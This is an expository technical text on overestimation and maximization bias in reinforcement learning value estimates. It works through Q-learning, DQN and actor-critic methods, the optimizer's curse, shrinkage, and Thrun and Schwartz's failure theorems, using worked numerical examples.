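# Overestimation and maximization bias in learned value functions

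## Action values, bootstrapping and what counts as overestimation

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. Many such systems estimate the reward that each available action will eventually bring, then act on the highest estimate and also use it to correct their other estimates. Overestimation bias is the average amount by which the estimates exceed what the system's behaviour actually earns. Part of it, maximization bias, is purely statistical, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to exceed the highest true value. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016), Thrun and Schwartz first investigated the problem in 1993, in the Q-learning algorithm.

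### States, returns and action values

We can define the terms using the example of a delivery robot that starts each round in a hall with a parcel. It can deliver that parcel, which earns a reward of 8 and ends the round, or drive to a storeroom, which earns nothing. The storeroom holds a light parcel and a heavy one, and the robot chooses one to deliver. The light parcel earns 6. The heavy one earns 20 if it arrives, but half the time the robot drops it and earns 0. Either choice ends the round.

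The hall and the storeroom are *states*, and the robot's options in each are its *actions*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. The *return* is the sum of rewards from some point on, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, … give a return of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. With γ = 0.9, a robot that drives to the storeroom and safely delivers the heavy parcel has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. If it drops the parcel, the return is 0.

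Neither number is a reliable guide to whether the trip was a good idea, because both depend on luck. The *action value* q_π(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following policy π, which averages out that luck. Under a policy that picks the heavy parcel, driving to the storeroom has an action value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under a policy that picks the light one, its value is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The *optimal* action value q*(s,a) is the highest that any policy achieves, which is 9 here. A robot that knew q* could behave optimally by taking the highest-valued action in every state.

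The robot has only estimates, usually written with a capital Q, because it does not know q* or any other true value. Suppose it has tried the heavy parcel four times and dropped it three times, so its average reward is 5, and this is its estimate. Suppose also that its estimate for driving to the storeroom is still 7 from the one round in which the heavy parcel arrived.

| State and action | True value if the robot picks the light parcel | Optimal value q* | Estimate Q |
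|---|---|---|---|
| Hall: deliver the waiting parcel | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Hall: drive to the storeroom | 5.4 | 9 | 7 |
| Storeroom: light parcel | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Storeroom: heavy parcel | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The *greedy action* in a state is the one with the highest estimate. In the storeroom, the greedy action is to choose the light parcel, which is a mistake caused by three unlucky drops.

### The Q-learning update

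The most direct way to improve an estimate is to play each round to its end and average the returns. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, does not wait that long. After every single step, in which action a in state s has brought reward r and led to state s′, it applies the update

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here α is a step size between 0 and 1, and r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) is the *target*, the number the estimate moves towards. When the robot drives to the storeroom, the reward is 0 and the highest estimate there is 6, so the target is 5.4. With α = 0.5, the estimate for the drive goes from 7 to 7 + 0.5 × (5.4 − 7) = 6.2.

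The robot could make that correction before picking anything up because the target already contains an estimate. Updating one estimate towards another is called *bootstrapping*. It speeds up learning because the robot can immediately use everything it has learned about the storeroom to update its estimates for the hall. But any error in the storeroom estimate carries over into the target. If three of the four heavy parcels had arrived instead of one, the robot's estimate for the heavy parcel would have been 15 and the target for the drive 13.5, well above the average return from any choice in the storeroom.

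The maximum in the target does two things in one stroke. It selects the next action, and it supplies the value of that action. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, make this visible by writing the target as

r + γ Q_eval( s′, argmax_a′ Q_sel(s′,a′) )

where argmax means "the action with the highest value", Q_sel does the selecting and Q_eval the valuing. In Q-learning both are the same Q. An error that lifts the heavy parcel to 15 therefore wins it the selection and then enters the target at full size. This double use of one set of estimates is what van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning* (2010), set out to break by valuing the chosen action with a second, independent set.

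Q-learning is also *off-policy*, meaning that it learns about one policy while following another. A robot that always took the greedy action would never touch the heavy parcel again, so it would never discover its mistake. A common alternative is ε-greedy behaviour, in which the robot picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the greedy one. Suppose the robot drives to the storeroom and then picks the heavy parcel at random. The Q-learning target for the drive is still 5.4, because it uses the maximum action value whatever the robot does next. An *on-policy* method such as Sarsa learns the value of the policy it is following, including exploration, so its target would use the action actually taken and equal 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

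When Q-learning stores a separate value for each state and action in a table, its estimates converge to q* as long as the robot keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Given unlimited experience, any overestimates therefore eventually disappear. But most problems of interest have far too many states for a table.

### Value networks, replay and the target network

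A neural network with parameters θ can replace the table, taking a state as input and outputting estimates Q(s,a;θ). What the network learns about one state also affects its estimates for similar states, so errors can spread between them. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a network on seven Atari video games. Their deep Q-network, or DQN, received the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, and had one output for each valid action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. A single pass through the network therefore gave all the values needed to compute the maximum. Training reduced the squared difference between Q(s,a;θ) and the Q-learning target. DQN beat all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

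Two devices made this kind of training workable. One is the *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions (s, a, r, s′) from which the algorithm draws random batches. In the 2013 system it held the most recent million frames. Mnih and colleagues give three reasons for using it. Each transition can be used in many updates, and random draws break up the strong correlation between consecutive frames. Replay also dampens a feedback loop in which the policy shapes the data it learns from. For example, if the greedy action is to move left, the newest data come mostly from the left of the screen, and if the greedy action then changes to moving right, the newest data come mostly from the right. Most transitions in the buffer come from older versions of the policy, so replay requires an off-policy method, which is part of why they chose Q-learning.

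The other device is the *target network*. In ordinary supervised learning the correct answers stay put while the network learns. In Q-learning the targets come from the network itself, so every update that changes the estimates also moves the numbers they are chasing. The 2015 version of DQN, trained on 49 games, computed its targets with a frozen copy of the network that it refreshed only periodically. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, this keeps the target from shifting with each gradient step. The interval between copies can be long: Nagarajan and colleagues use 7,500 updates. If θ⁻ stands for the parameters of the copy, the DQN target is

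r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′;θ⁻)

The frozen copy is there for stability. It does not cure overestimation, because the same network still both selects the next action and estimates its value.

### Actors and critics

DQN needs a separate output for every action, so it can't handle continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint. Dividing the range into discrete settings does not help much. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, give the example of an arm with seven joints, where even three settings per joint make 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and delicate movements need far finer settings. Searching the continuous range for the best action at every time step would be too slow.

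Their algorithm, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient or DDPG, trains a second network to do the choosing. The *actor* μ(s) takes in a state and puts out an action. The *critic* Q(s,a) takes in a state and an action and puts out a value. The critic learns much as in DQN, from a replay buffer, except that its target has no maximum in it:

r + γ Q′( s′, μ′(s′) )

where Q′ and μ′ are target copies of critic and actor. These copies change a little at every step instead of jumping at intervals: θ′ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ′, with τ much smaller than 1. Lillicrap and colleagues needed both copies to train the critic reliably. They acknowledge that the delay may slow learning, since new value estimates take longer to spread, but found the gain in stability well worth it.

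The actor learns only from the critic. For each state in a batch, the algorithm computes the direction in which a small change of action would raise the critic's output, and adjusts the actor's parameters to move its action that way. *Reward Machines* (2020), a later paper that builds on DDPG, describes training as moving the actor's output towards the argmax of the critic. The trained policy therefore approximates the maximum, and training moves the actor towards actions that the critic rates too highly, just as an explicit maximum would select them.

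DDPG explores by adding random noise to the actor's output. It can do this because it is off-policy. The noise affects which data the agent collects, but the critic's target always uses the target actor's action without noise. *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks* (2025) still starts from the same design of an actor, a critic, stored experience and softly updated copies of both networks.

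### Too high compared with what?

Papers use "overestimation" in two senses, often without specifying which. In one, an estimate is too high when it exceeds the optimal value, Q(s,a) > q*(s,a). This is the natural standard for Q-learning theory, because Q-learning is designed to estimate q*. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021), for instance, proves that if the initial errors average zero, the expected estimate never falls below q*.

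In the other sense, an estimate is too high when it exceeds the true value under the corresponding policy π, Q(s,a) > q_π(s,a). For Q-learning and DQN, Nagarajan and colleagues take π to be the greedy policy with respect to the current Q. For an actor-critic method, π is the actor's policy, since *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes the critic's purpose as approximating the actor's action-value function.

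No policy does better than q*, so an estimate above q* is also above q_π for every policy π. But an estimate can be above q_π for a particular policy and still be below q*. For example, the robot's estimate for the drive to the storeroom is 6.2 after the update. The greedy policy would then pick the light parcel, which makes the drive worth 5.4, so the estimate overestimates the value of the robot's own behaviour by 0.8. It also underestimates the optimal value, which is 9, by 2.8.

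Deep reinforcement learning mostly uses the second standard because q* is unknown for an Atari game or a simulated walking robot, but researchers can run the learned policy and add up the rewards. Lillicrap and colleagues checked DDPG this way and found its estimates free of systematic bias on simple tasks and worse on harder ones. Van Hasselt and colleagues use both standards in one paper. Their theorem about the maximum compares estimates with optimal values, and their Atari experiments compare them with the returns of the learned policy. The theorem assumes a state in which all actions have equal optimal values. If that holds in every state, every policy is optimal and the two standards coincide, but few real tasks are like that.

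The second standard changes when the greedy policy changes. Suppose a few more safe deliveries bring the robot's estimate for the heavy parcel up to its true value of 10. The greedy policy now picks the heavy parcel, so the true value of driving to the storeroom rises from 5.4 to 9, and the unchanged estimate of 6.2 goes from an overestimate to an underestimate. A shrinking gap between estimates and returns can therefore mean that the estimates came down or that the policy got better. From here on, "overestimation" refers to the second sense unless stated otherwise, and "overestimation bias" is its average over many states and actions. One disappointing round is not evidence of overestimation, because a robot with an accurate estimate of 9 for the drive would still receive nothing half the time.

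### Why the size of the error is not the harm

Estimates can be far too high without doing any damage. If every action value in every state rises by 50, the storeroom estimates become 56 and 55 instead of 6 and 5, and the greedy action stays the same. The shift would not affect an actor either, because adding a constant to the critic does not change the direction in which its output rises. Before presenting any evidence of harm, van Hasselt and colleagues point out that a uniform shift preserves the order of the estimates, which is what matters for the policy.

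However, the shift has to be uniform across states as well as actions. If only the two storeroom estimates rise, by 4 each, to 10 and 9, the light parcel still ranks first inside the storeroom. But further updates now move the estimate for driving there towards 0.9 × 10 = 9. Once that estimate passes 8, the greedy robot gives up a certain 8 in the hall for a trip worth 5.4.

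## Why the highest of several noisy estimates is too high

The storeroom estimates can be too high even without bootstrapping or a second decision. Suppose the storeroom holds two heavy parcels, and each earns 20 or 0 with equal probability, so each has a true value of 10. The robot tries each parcel once. Its two estimates are equally likely to be 20 and 20, 20 and 0, 0 and 20, or 0 and 0. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 20 in three cases out of four, so it averages 15 even though both parcels are worth 10.

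### Selecting the lucky errors

Take n options with true values μ₁, …, μₙ and estimates X₁, …, Xₙ. Suppose every estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it is right on average: E[Xᵢ] = μᵢ, where E stands for the average over all the ways the noise could turn out. Then

E[ maxᵢ Xᵢ ] ≥ maxᵢ μᵢ

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of f(X) is at least f of the average of X for any convex function f. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. The maximum is convex, so using it as f gives the inequality above. For example, the outcomes (20, 0) and (0, 20) each have a maximum of 20, so their maxima average 20, while averaging the outcomes option by option gives (10, 10), whose maximum is 10.

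Suppose option j has the highest true value, μⱼ, and its estimate Xⱼ averages to μⱼ. The highest estimate is never below Xⱼ, so its average can't be below μⱼ. The average is above μⱼ if another option's estimate is sometimes higher than Xⱼ. This happens because the maximum tends to select estimates with positive errors, since a negative error makes an option less likely to rank first.

The inequality is strict in almost every real case. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that the two sides are equal only if every truly best option is certain to have the highest estimate. If two options are tied for best, their estimates must always be the same for equality to hold.

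### How the error grows with the number of options

The size of the excess depends on the noise, and the standard example makes all true values equal to 0 and gives the estimates independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is below x only if all n are, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the probability that one standard normal error is below x. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and its mean is

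E[max] = ∫ x · n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

with φ the normal density. This comes to 0.85 for 3 options, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100. Even with three options, the chance that the highest estimate is below its true value is only 1 in 8, since all three errors would have to be negative.

If the errors have standard deviation σ, these numbers are multiplied by σ. An estimate that averages k independent rewards has a standard deviation proportional to 1/√k, so averaging four times as many rewards halves the excess.

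There is also a simple upper bound. For any t > 0,

exp( t E[max] ) ≤ E[ exp(t max) ] ≤ Σᵢ E[ exp(tXᵢ) ] = n exp(t²/2)

The first step is Jensen's inequality again, and the second holds because a sum of positive terms is larger than its largest term. The last step is a property of the normal distribution. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max] ≤ (ln n)/t + t/2. The right side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n), where it also equals √(2 ln n). This grows slowly, so going from 10 options to 100 adds less than one standard deviation.

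Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked with errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, which allow an exact formula. Rescale each error to lie between 0 and 1. The highest of n such numbers is below y with probability yⁿ, so its mean is n/(n+1). Scaling back gives

E[max] = ε ( 2n/(n+1) − 1 ) = ε (n−1)/(n+1)

In a Q-learning target, the discount factor γ multiplies this excess. The excess is ε/3 with two actions and 2ε/3 with five. It stays below ε for any number of actions, because no error can exceed ε. Normal errors are unbounded, so they put no such limit on the excess. The table compares uniform and normal errors, with ε set to √3 so that both have a standard deviation of 1.

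| Options | Expected maximum, normal errors | Upper bound √(2 ln n) | Expected maximum, uniform errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 1.70 |

The shape of the error distribution hardly matters when there are few options, but it matters a good deal when there are a hundred, because the maximum then depends on how often very large errors occur.

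The size of the overestimate also depends on whether the errors are independent. Thrun and Schwartz acknowledge that the errors of a function approximator such as a neural network generally are not, and they found the effect of this hard to quantify. The effect can be calculated in the simple case where every pair of normal errors has the same correlation ρ. Each error is then the sum of a part that all options share and a part of its own. The shared part moves all the estimates together and averages out, so only the separate parts contribute to the expected maximum. This makes it √(1−ρ) times as large as it would be with independent errors, or half as large when the correlation is 0.75.

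### A guarantee without independence

Van Hasselt and colleagues give a non-probabilistic lower bound on the overestimation. They consider a state where all n ≥ 2 actions have the same true value, and the estimation errors sum to zero and have mean square C > 0. The highest estimate then exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(n−1)).

They prove this by contradiction, but there is a shorter route. Let M be the highest error. The differences M − eᵢ are never negative, and because the errors cancel, the differences add up to nM. For the same reason their squares add up to nM² + nC. The squares of non-negative numbers never add up to more than the square of their sum, so

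nM² + nC ≤ n²M²

which rearranges to M ≥ √(C/(n−1)).

This bound falls as the number of actions rises. With C = 1, it is 1 for two actions, 0.5 for five and 0.1 for 101. It falls because it describes the most favourable arrangement of errors, in which one action has a large negative error and the others split the offsetting positive error equally. With 101 actions, one estimate is too low by 10 and the other hundred are too high by 0.1 each. Nearly all the squared error is then in an action that doesn't affect the maximum, and each other action's share of the positive error shrinks as actions are added. Ordinary noise almost never produces this arrangement. When van Hasselt and colleagues simulated independent normal errors, the bias of a single Q-learning update rose with the number of actions, and they call the falling bound an artefact of considering the most favourable case.

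The bound requires the errors to cancel exactly within the state. If every estimate in a state is too low by 1, the highest estimate is 1 below the highest true value.

The average excess also has an upper limit. Van Hasselt cites a 1985 result by Aven showing that, for unbiased estimates with any true values and any variances, the average excess is at most √(S(n−1)/n), where S is the sum of the variances. With unit variances the limit is √(n−1), or about 10 for a hundred options, far above the average of 2.51 for independent normal errors. Two estimates reach the limit if their errors are always +1 and −1, in random order.

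### Winning bids and disappointing decisions

The same effect occurs when oil companies bid in auctions. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, described it in a 1971 paper on competitive bidding, which was the first to use the term *winner's curse*, according to the magazine AAPG Explorer. Thaler (1988) explains it with drilling rights that are worth the same amount to every bidder. Each company estimates that amount, and the one with the highest estimate tends to bid the most. The winner has therefore probably guessed too high, even if the companies' estimates are right on average. Thaler suggests auctioning a jar of coins to a class of students. The average bid will very probably be below the value of the coins, because people dislike risk, and the winning bid will very probably be above it.

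A person choosing between investments has one estimate for each and picks the highest, just as an auction selects the highest of several bidders' estimates of a single item. In 1984, Harrison and March studied what happens after such a choice. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* uses their term *postdecision surprise* for the chosen option's actual value minus the value the decision maker expected. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that choosing the highest of several unbiased estimates makes this surprise negative on average. They call this effect the *optimizer's curse* and the average shortfall the *expected disappointment*.

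Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that picking the option with the highest expected payoff can be the best available choice even though its estimated payoff is too optimistic. He and two colleagues had independently found the optimizer's curse in decision trees and published the result in 2007. In their trees, a decision maker picks the better-looking of two options in each of many situations and then averages the expected payoffs to value the whole tree. The selection in each situation makes that average too high.

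### Gaps between the true values

Overestimation is greatest when all actions have equal true values. Thrun and Schwartz note that if the errors are bounded, it disappears when the best action's range of possible estimates lies entirely above those of the other actions. They expected it to be large in navigation, where several movements often lead to almost equally good places, and small in games, where a position usually offers few good moves.

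Smith and Winkler measured the effect of such gaps with three options whose true values are −Δ, 0 and Δ and whose estimates have standard normal errors. The disappointment figures they published in 2006 were wrong. In *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) attribute this to an error in their simulation and give new figures, some of which appear below.

| Gap Δ | Expected disappointment, corrected | As printed in 2006 | Probability of choosing the best option |
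|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

Gaps shrink the disappointment, but much more slowly than in the original figures. At a gap of one standard deviation, the disappointment is still 0.54, nearly two thirds of its value with no gap.

The printed 0.22 is, as it happens, the right answer to another question. At Δ = 1 the highest estimate averages 1.22, which is 0.22 above the best true value. But the decision maker does not always get the best option. More than a quarter of the time the noise leads to a worse one, and on average this costs another 0.32. Disappointment contains both amounts:

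estimate − value of chosen option = (estimate − best value) + (best value − value of chosen option)

As with action values, the highest estimate can be compared with the true value of either the best option or the chosen option. Even when its excess over the first is small, its excess over the second can be several times larger.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates before choosing, using what the decision maker knows about the options in general. This knowledge takes the form of a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true values before any estimate arrives. Suppose the prior is normal with mean m₀ and variance τ², and each estimate v has a normal error with variance σ². Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior mean*, the average true value of an option with that estimate:

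(σ² m₀ + τ² v) / (σ² + τ²)

This pulls every estimate towards m₀, and it pulls noisier estimates more strongly. The decision maker picks the option with the highest posterior mean and expects to receive that amount.

With three options, m₀ = 0 and τ² = σ² = 1, the estimates have a variance of 2, half from the spread of the true values and half from the noise. The highest estimate averages 0.85 × √2 = 1.20. Bayes' rule halves every estimate, so the decision maker expects 0.60 on average, which is also the average true value of the chosen option. There is therefore no disappointment on average. This holds for any rule that selects an option using only the estimates, because the posterior mean is the average true value given all of them. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives this proof and adds that choosing by posterior means earns at least as much on average as choosing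 by the raw estimates.

All this assumes that the prior is right. If the true values have a variance of 1 but the decision maker assumes 9, the rule keeps nine tenths of each estimate. The decision maker then expects 1.08 but receives 0.60, a disappointment of 0.48. If the assumed variance is 0.25, the rule keeps only a fifth of each estimate. The decision maker then expects 0.24 and again receives 0.60, so they underestimate the value by 0.36. A wrong prior mean causes a similar error. If m₀ = 2 and the assumed variance is correct, every posterior mean is too high by 1.

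In these examples the decision maker chooses the same option under any of the priors, because all the estimates are equally noisy. With unequal noise, the prior can change the choice. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled as holding 50 coins. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of them shows 60. All nine actually hold 45. Suppose that noise is treated as normal, with a standard deviation of about 8, and the prior mean is 45 coins. If the prior has a standard deviation of 5, the posterior mean for the box marked 60 is about 49, and the decision maker correctly takes the box of 50. If it has a standard deviation of 10, the posterior mean is about 54, and the decision maker takes the wrong box.

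Even a correct prior removes the overestimation only on average over the problems it describes. If three options all have a true value of exactly 0, halving the estimates only reduces the overestimation from 0.85 to 0.42. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction for product experiments at Meta. A good prior is enough correction for a company that tests many different changes and launches the promising ones, but not for one that tests a single change many times and judges its effect only from the successful tests.

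Mudd and colleagues let the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments because a good prior is hard to guarantee. On 167 real experiments that had each been repeated, the unadjusted estimates had a mean absolute error of 0.00128. Shrinking them all with one common prior reduced the error to 0.00112, and the more flexible method reduced it to 0.00101. These gains are modest, even though the adjustment is perfect in theory.

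### No estimator is unbiased in general

Van Hasselt reviews proofs that, for normal errors and several other common distributions, no formula can estimate the highest true value without bias unless it uses a prior. Suppose option B has a true value of 0 and the true value of option A rises from −1 to 1. The higher of the two stays at 0 until A passes B and then rises with A, so its graph has a sharp corner. With normal noise, the average result of any estimator changes smoothly as the true values change. A smooth curve can't match a corner exactly, so an estimator may be unbiased for particular true values but not for all of them.

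Bayesian estimates of the maximum can also be too high. In Van Hasselt's example, two fair coins are each tossed twice to estimate the higher of their probabilities of heads, which is 0.5. With a prior in which every probability is equally likely, the Bayesian estimate averages 0.658. Van Hasselt reports that this is slightly worse than taking the higher observed proportion of heads, which he mistakenly says averages 21/32, or 0.656. The higher proportion is 1 with probability 7/16, 0.5 with probability 1/2, and 0 with probability 1/16, so it averages 11/16, or 0.688, and the Bayesian estimate is the less biased of the two. The Bayesian estimate is still far too high because, under the prior, the expected value of the higher probability is already 2/3 before the first toss.

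The main alternative to taking the highest estimate is cross-validation, which uses one part of the data to select an option and another part to estimate its value. The double estimator is based on this idea. Van Hasselt proves that the bias of cross-validation is never positive, and that it is negative whenever there is any chance of selecting an option that is not the best. If all true values are equal, every option is the best, so cross-validation is unbiased in the case where taking the highest estimate has the largest bias.

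He compared the two on simulated web advertisements, using each to estimate the highest click rate. In one test, 1,000 advertisements all had a click rate of 50%, and 100 visitors saw each. The maximum overestimated the rate by more than 15 percentage points. The normal formula gives about 16 points, since each estimate has a standard deviation of 5 points and the highest of 1,000 standard normal errors averages 3.24. In another test, the click rates ranged from 2% to 5%, and 300,000 visitors were divided equally among the advertisements. The maximum was the least accurate of all the methods with 3,000 advertisements, but the most accurate with 30, when each advertisement had 10,000 visitors and the noise was only about a fifth of a percentage point. With 30 advertisements, even the least biased version of cross-validation underestimated the highest rate by more on average than the maximum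 overestimated it.

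## How the error enters a learned value function and spreads

In the advertisement tests, every error came from chance and shrank as more visitors arrived. A reinforcement learning system's action values also contain other kinds of error, some of which remain however much data the system collects. Bootstrapping then carries these errors from each state to the states before it.

### Where the errors come from

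The most familiar source of error is chance in the task itself, such as the delivery robot dropping half its heavy parcels. *ADDQ* (Döring, Wille and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this randomness, which learning cannot remove, from the robot's uncertainty about the average reward, which more deliveries reduce. The two are linked because a more variable reward takes more samples to average out. If a tabular learner uses a step size of 1/N on the Nth try of an action, its estimate for an action that ends the episode is the average of the rewards received, so the error shrinks as it tries the action more often.

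With a constant step size α, the noise in the estimate never shrinks to zero, because the newest reward always gets the same weight. If rewards have standard deviation σ, the estimate keeps fluctuating with standard deviation σ√(α/(2−α)), which is 0.23σ for α = 0.1 and 0.07σ for α = 0.01. Most deep reinforcement learning uses a constant step size, or *learning rate*. In *An Investigation Into the Effect of the Learning Rate on Overestimation Bias*, Chen, Schomaker and Wiering trained networks to navigate mazes of 100 and 1,000 cells. Overestimation appeared at the higher learning rates but not at the lower ones, and lowering the rate during training reduced it.

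A network can also be too rigid to represent the true values. More data does not fix this, and Thrun and Schwartz expected a network of fixed size to keep some error in most tasks. They contrasted such networks with methods that store every example, whose errors can approach zero as examples accumulate.

A very flexible network can fit the target values at every state in its data and still be badly wrong at states in between. These errors shrink as the robot collects data from those states, but a robot that mostly takes the greedy action may be slow to collect it.

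Bootstrapping is another source of error because its targets change during training, so the network is always fitting values that are partly out of date. More data corrects this only once the estimates and the policy stabilize.

### Overestimation from perfect samples

The lower bound on the highest error in a state, √(C/(n−1)), holds whatever the source of the errors. Van Hasselt and colleagues illustrated this with an example with no randomness. A state is a number from −6 to 6, and each state has 10 actions with the same true value, sin(s) in one version and 2exp(−s²) in another. For each action, they fitted a polynomial to the exact true values at 11 of the 13 whole-number states, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states each time.

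The highest of the ten fitted curves was above the true value almost everywhere. Polynomials of degree 6 were too rigid to match even the sampled values. Those of degree 9 could fit the samples, but they had larger errors in the unsampled states and overestimated more. Thrun and Schwartz had blamed inflexible approximators for the bias, but this result suggests that a bigger network may not remove it.

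The example depends on the missing pairs differing between actions. If all ten actions had the same samples, the ten curves would coincide, and taking the maximum would add no error beyond what they shared. Using polynomials probably also exaggerates the effect, since high-degree polynomials tend to swing widely between evenly spaced points. But uneven coverage is normal in reinforcement learning. A robot, for example, rarely tries every action equally often in every state.

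### One inflated target, followed back

Suppose the robot must drive down a long corridor and receives a reward of 1 at the end and nothing before. Let c = ε(n−1)/(n+1), which is the average excess of the highest of n equally good actions when errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε. The target for the last action is the reward itself, so it has no excess. One step earlier the target averages γ(1 + c), which is too high by γc. Another step back, it averages γ(γ(1 + c) + c), which contains the first excess, discounted once more, and a new one. After m such backups the average estimate is

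q_m = γᵐ + c(γ + γ² + … + γᵐ) = γᵐ + B(1 − γᵐ), where B = γc/(1−γ)

The first term is the true value and the second is the bias. Each backup shrinks the existing bias to γ times its size and adds γc, so the bias rises toward B, where the two effects balance.

With ε = 0.05 and five actions, c is only 0.033. But at γ = 0.99, B is 3.3, even though the largest reward is 1 and no return can exceed 1.

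| Backups from the last action | True value | Bias | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 1.22 |
| 60 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 2.04 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 3.14 | 3.19 |
| Limit | 0.00 | 3.30 | 3.30 |

The same errors at γ = 0.9 would give a limit of only 0.3, so most of the inflation comes from the long horizon and very little from any single target.

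This worst case assumes that all the actions in each state have equal true values, since any gap between them would reduce the excess below c. It also assumes that the errors are independent and stay just as large at every backup, however long training continues. If all the actions really were equally good, the robot could not make a wrong choice, so near-ties are the more realistic danger. At γ = 0.99, one wasted step lowers the robot's return by at most 0.01, while the errors reach 0.05, so the excess can stay close to c in a task where choices do matter.

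A simulation in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) added normally distributed noise with a mean of zero to the next-state values inside each target. With the Q-learning target, the estimates converged above the optimal values. The simulation compared this with a Sarsa-type target, which averages the noisy values over the policy's actions, so the noise cancels out in the long run.

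Bootstrapping less often also limits the accumulation. If each target adds up h actual rewards before using an estimate, the bias settles where b = γʰ(b + c). In the corridor, setting h = 10 lowers the limit from 3.3 to 0.32. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) derives the same scaling for a critic that values sequences of h actions. The critic's accumulated error grows with 1/(1−γʰ) instead of 1/(1−γ), which reduces it by a factor of up to h when γ is close to 1. Thrun and Schwartz had already suggested mixing more of the observed rewards into the targets for this reason.

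### When Q-learning should fail

The inflation in the corridor is uneven, so it can reverse the order of the estimates. Rewriting the formula as q_m = B + γᵐ(1 − B) shows when this happens. If B is below 1, the estimate falls with distance from the goal, as it should. If B is above 1, the estimate rises with distance, and turning back looks better than going on. B exceeds 1 exactly when

γ > 1/(1 + c)

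This is the first of Thrun and Schwartz's three failure theorems. For c = 0.033 the threshold is 0.968, so Q-learning should fail at γ = 0.99 under these assumptions.

Failure comes more easily if the robot has already learned all the later values correctly. When every estimate is inflated, the value of the second step rises along with that of the first, which partly preserves the gap between them. When only the first is inflated, nothing offsets the error. On a path of length L, the correct values of the first two steps are γᴸ and γᴸ⁻¹, so an excess of γc reverses their order if

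γᴸ⁻¹ − γᴸ < γc

This is the third theorem, and it rules out discount factors that are too low as well as those that are too high. A γ close to 1 makes neighbouring values nearly equal. A low γ makes all values far from the goal so small that the differences between them are tiny too. The best compromise is γ = (L−2)/(L−1), and if the order is wrong even there, no discount factor works. Putting this γ into the inequality gives the second theorem, by which Q-learning should fail whenever

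ε > (n+1)/(n−1) × (L−2)ᴸ⁻² / (L−1)ᴸ⁻¹

The table gives the largest error this allows.

| Path length L | 2 actions | 5 actions | 20 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12991 | 0.06495 | 0.04786 |
| 20 | 0.05966 | 0.02983 | 0.02198 |
| 60 | 0.01886 | 0.00943 | 0.00695 |
| 100 | 0.01120 | 0.00560 | 0.00412 |
| 1,000 | 0.00110 | 0.00055 | 0.00040 |

A path of 60 steps with five actions needs errors below 0.00943, less than 1% of the reward at the goal. For long paths, this limit is roughly proportional to 1/L, where L is the number of steps. With ε = 0.05 and five actions, the workable discount factors run from 0.377 to 0.963 for 5 steps and from 0.879 to 0.934 for 12 steps, and none work for 13. Thrun and Schwartz put the longest learnable path at 11 steps, but by their own figures, some discount factors still work at 12.

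These theorems concern average estimates under idealised errors. If the estimates are in the wrong order along the path, a wrong choice is likely, but not every run will necessarily fail.

Thrun and Schwartz also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. It had five actions and received 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. Of the six ways they tried to approximate the action values, the best stored past examples and interpolated between them, but it failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. The first theorem predicts this failure if ε is above about 0.031. Thrun and Schwartz do not report the size of the errors, so the result is consistent with the theory but does not test its numerical predictions.

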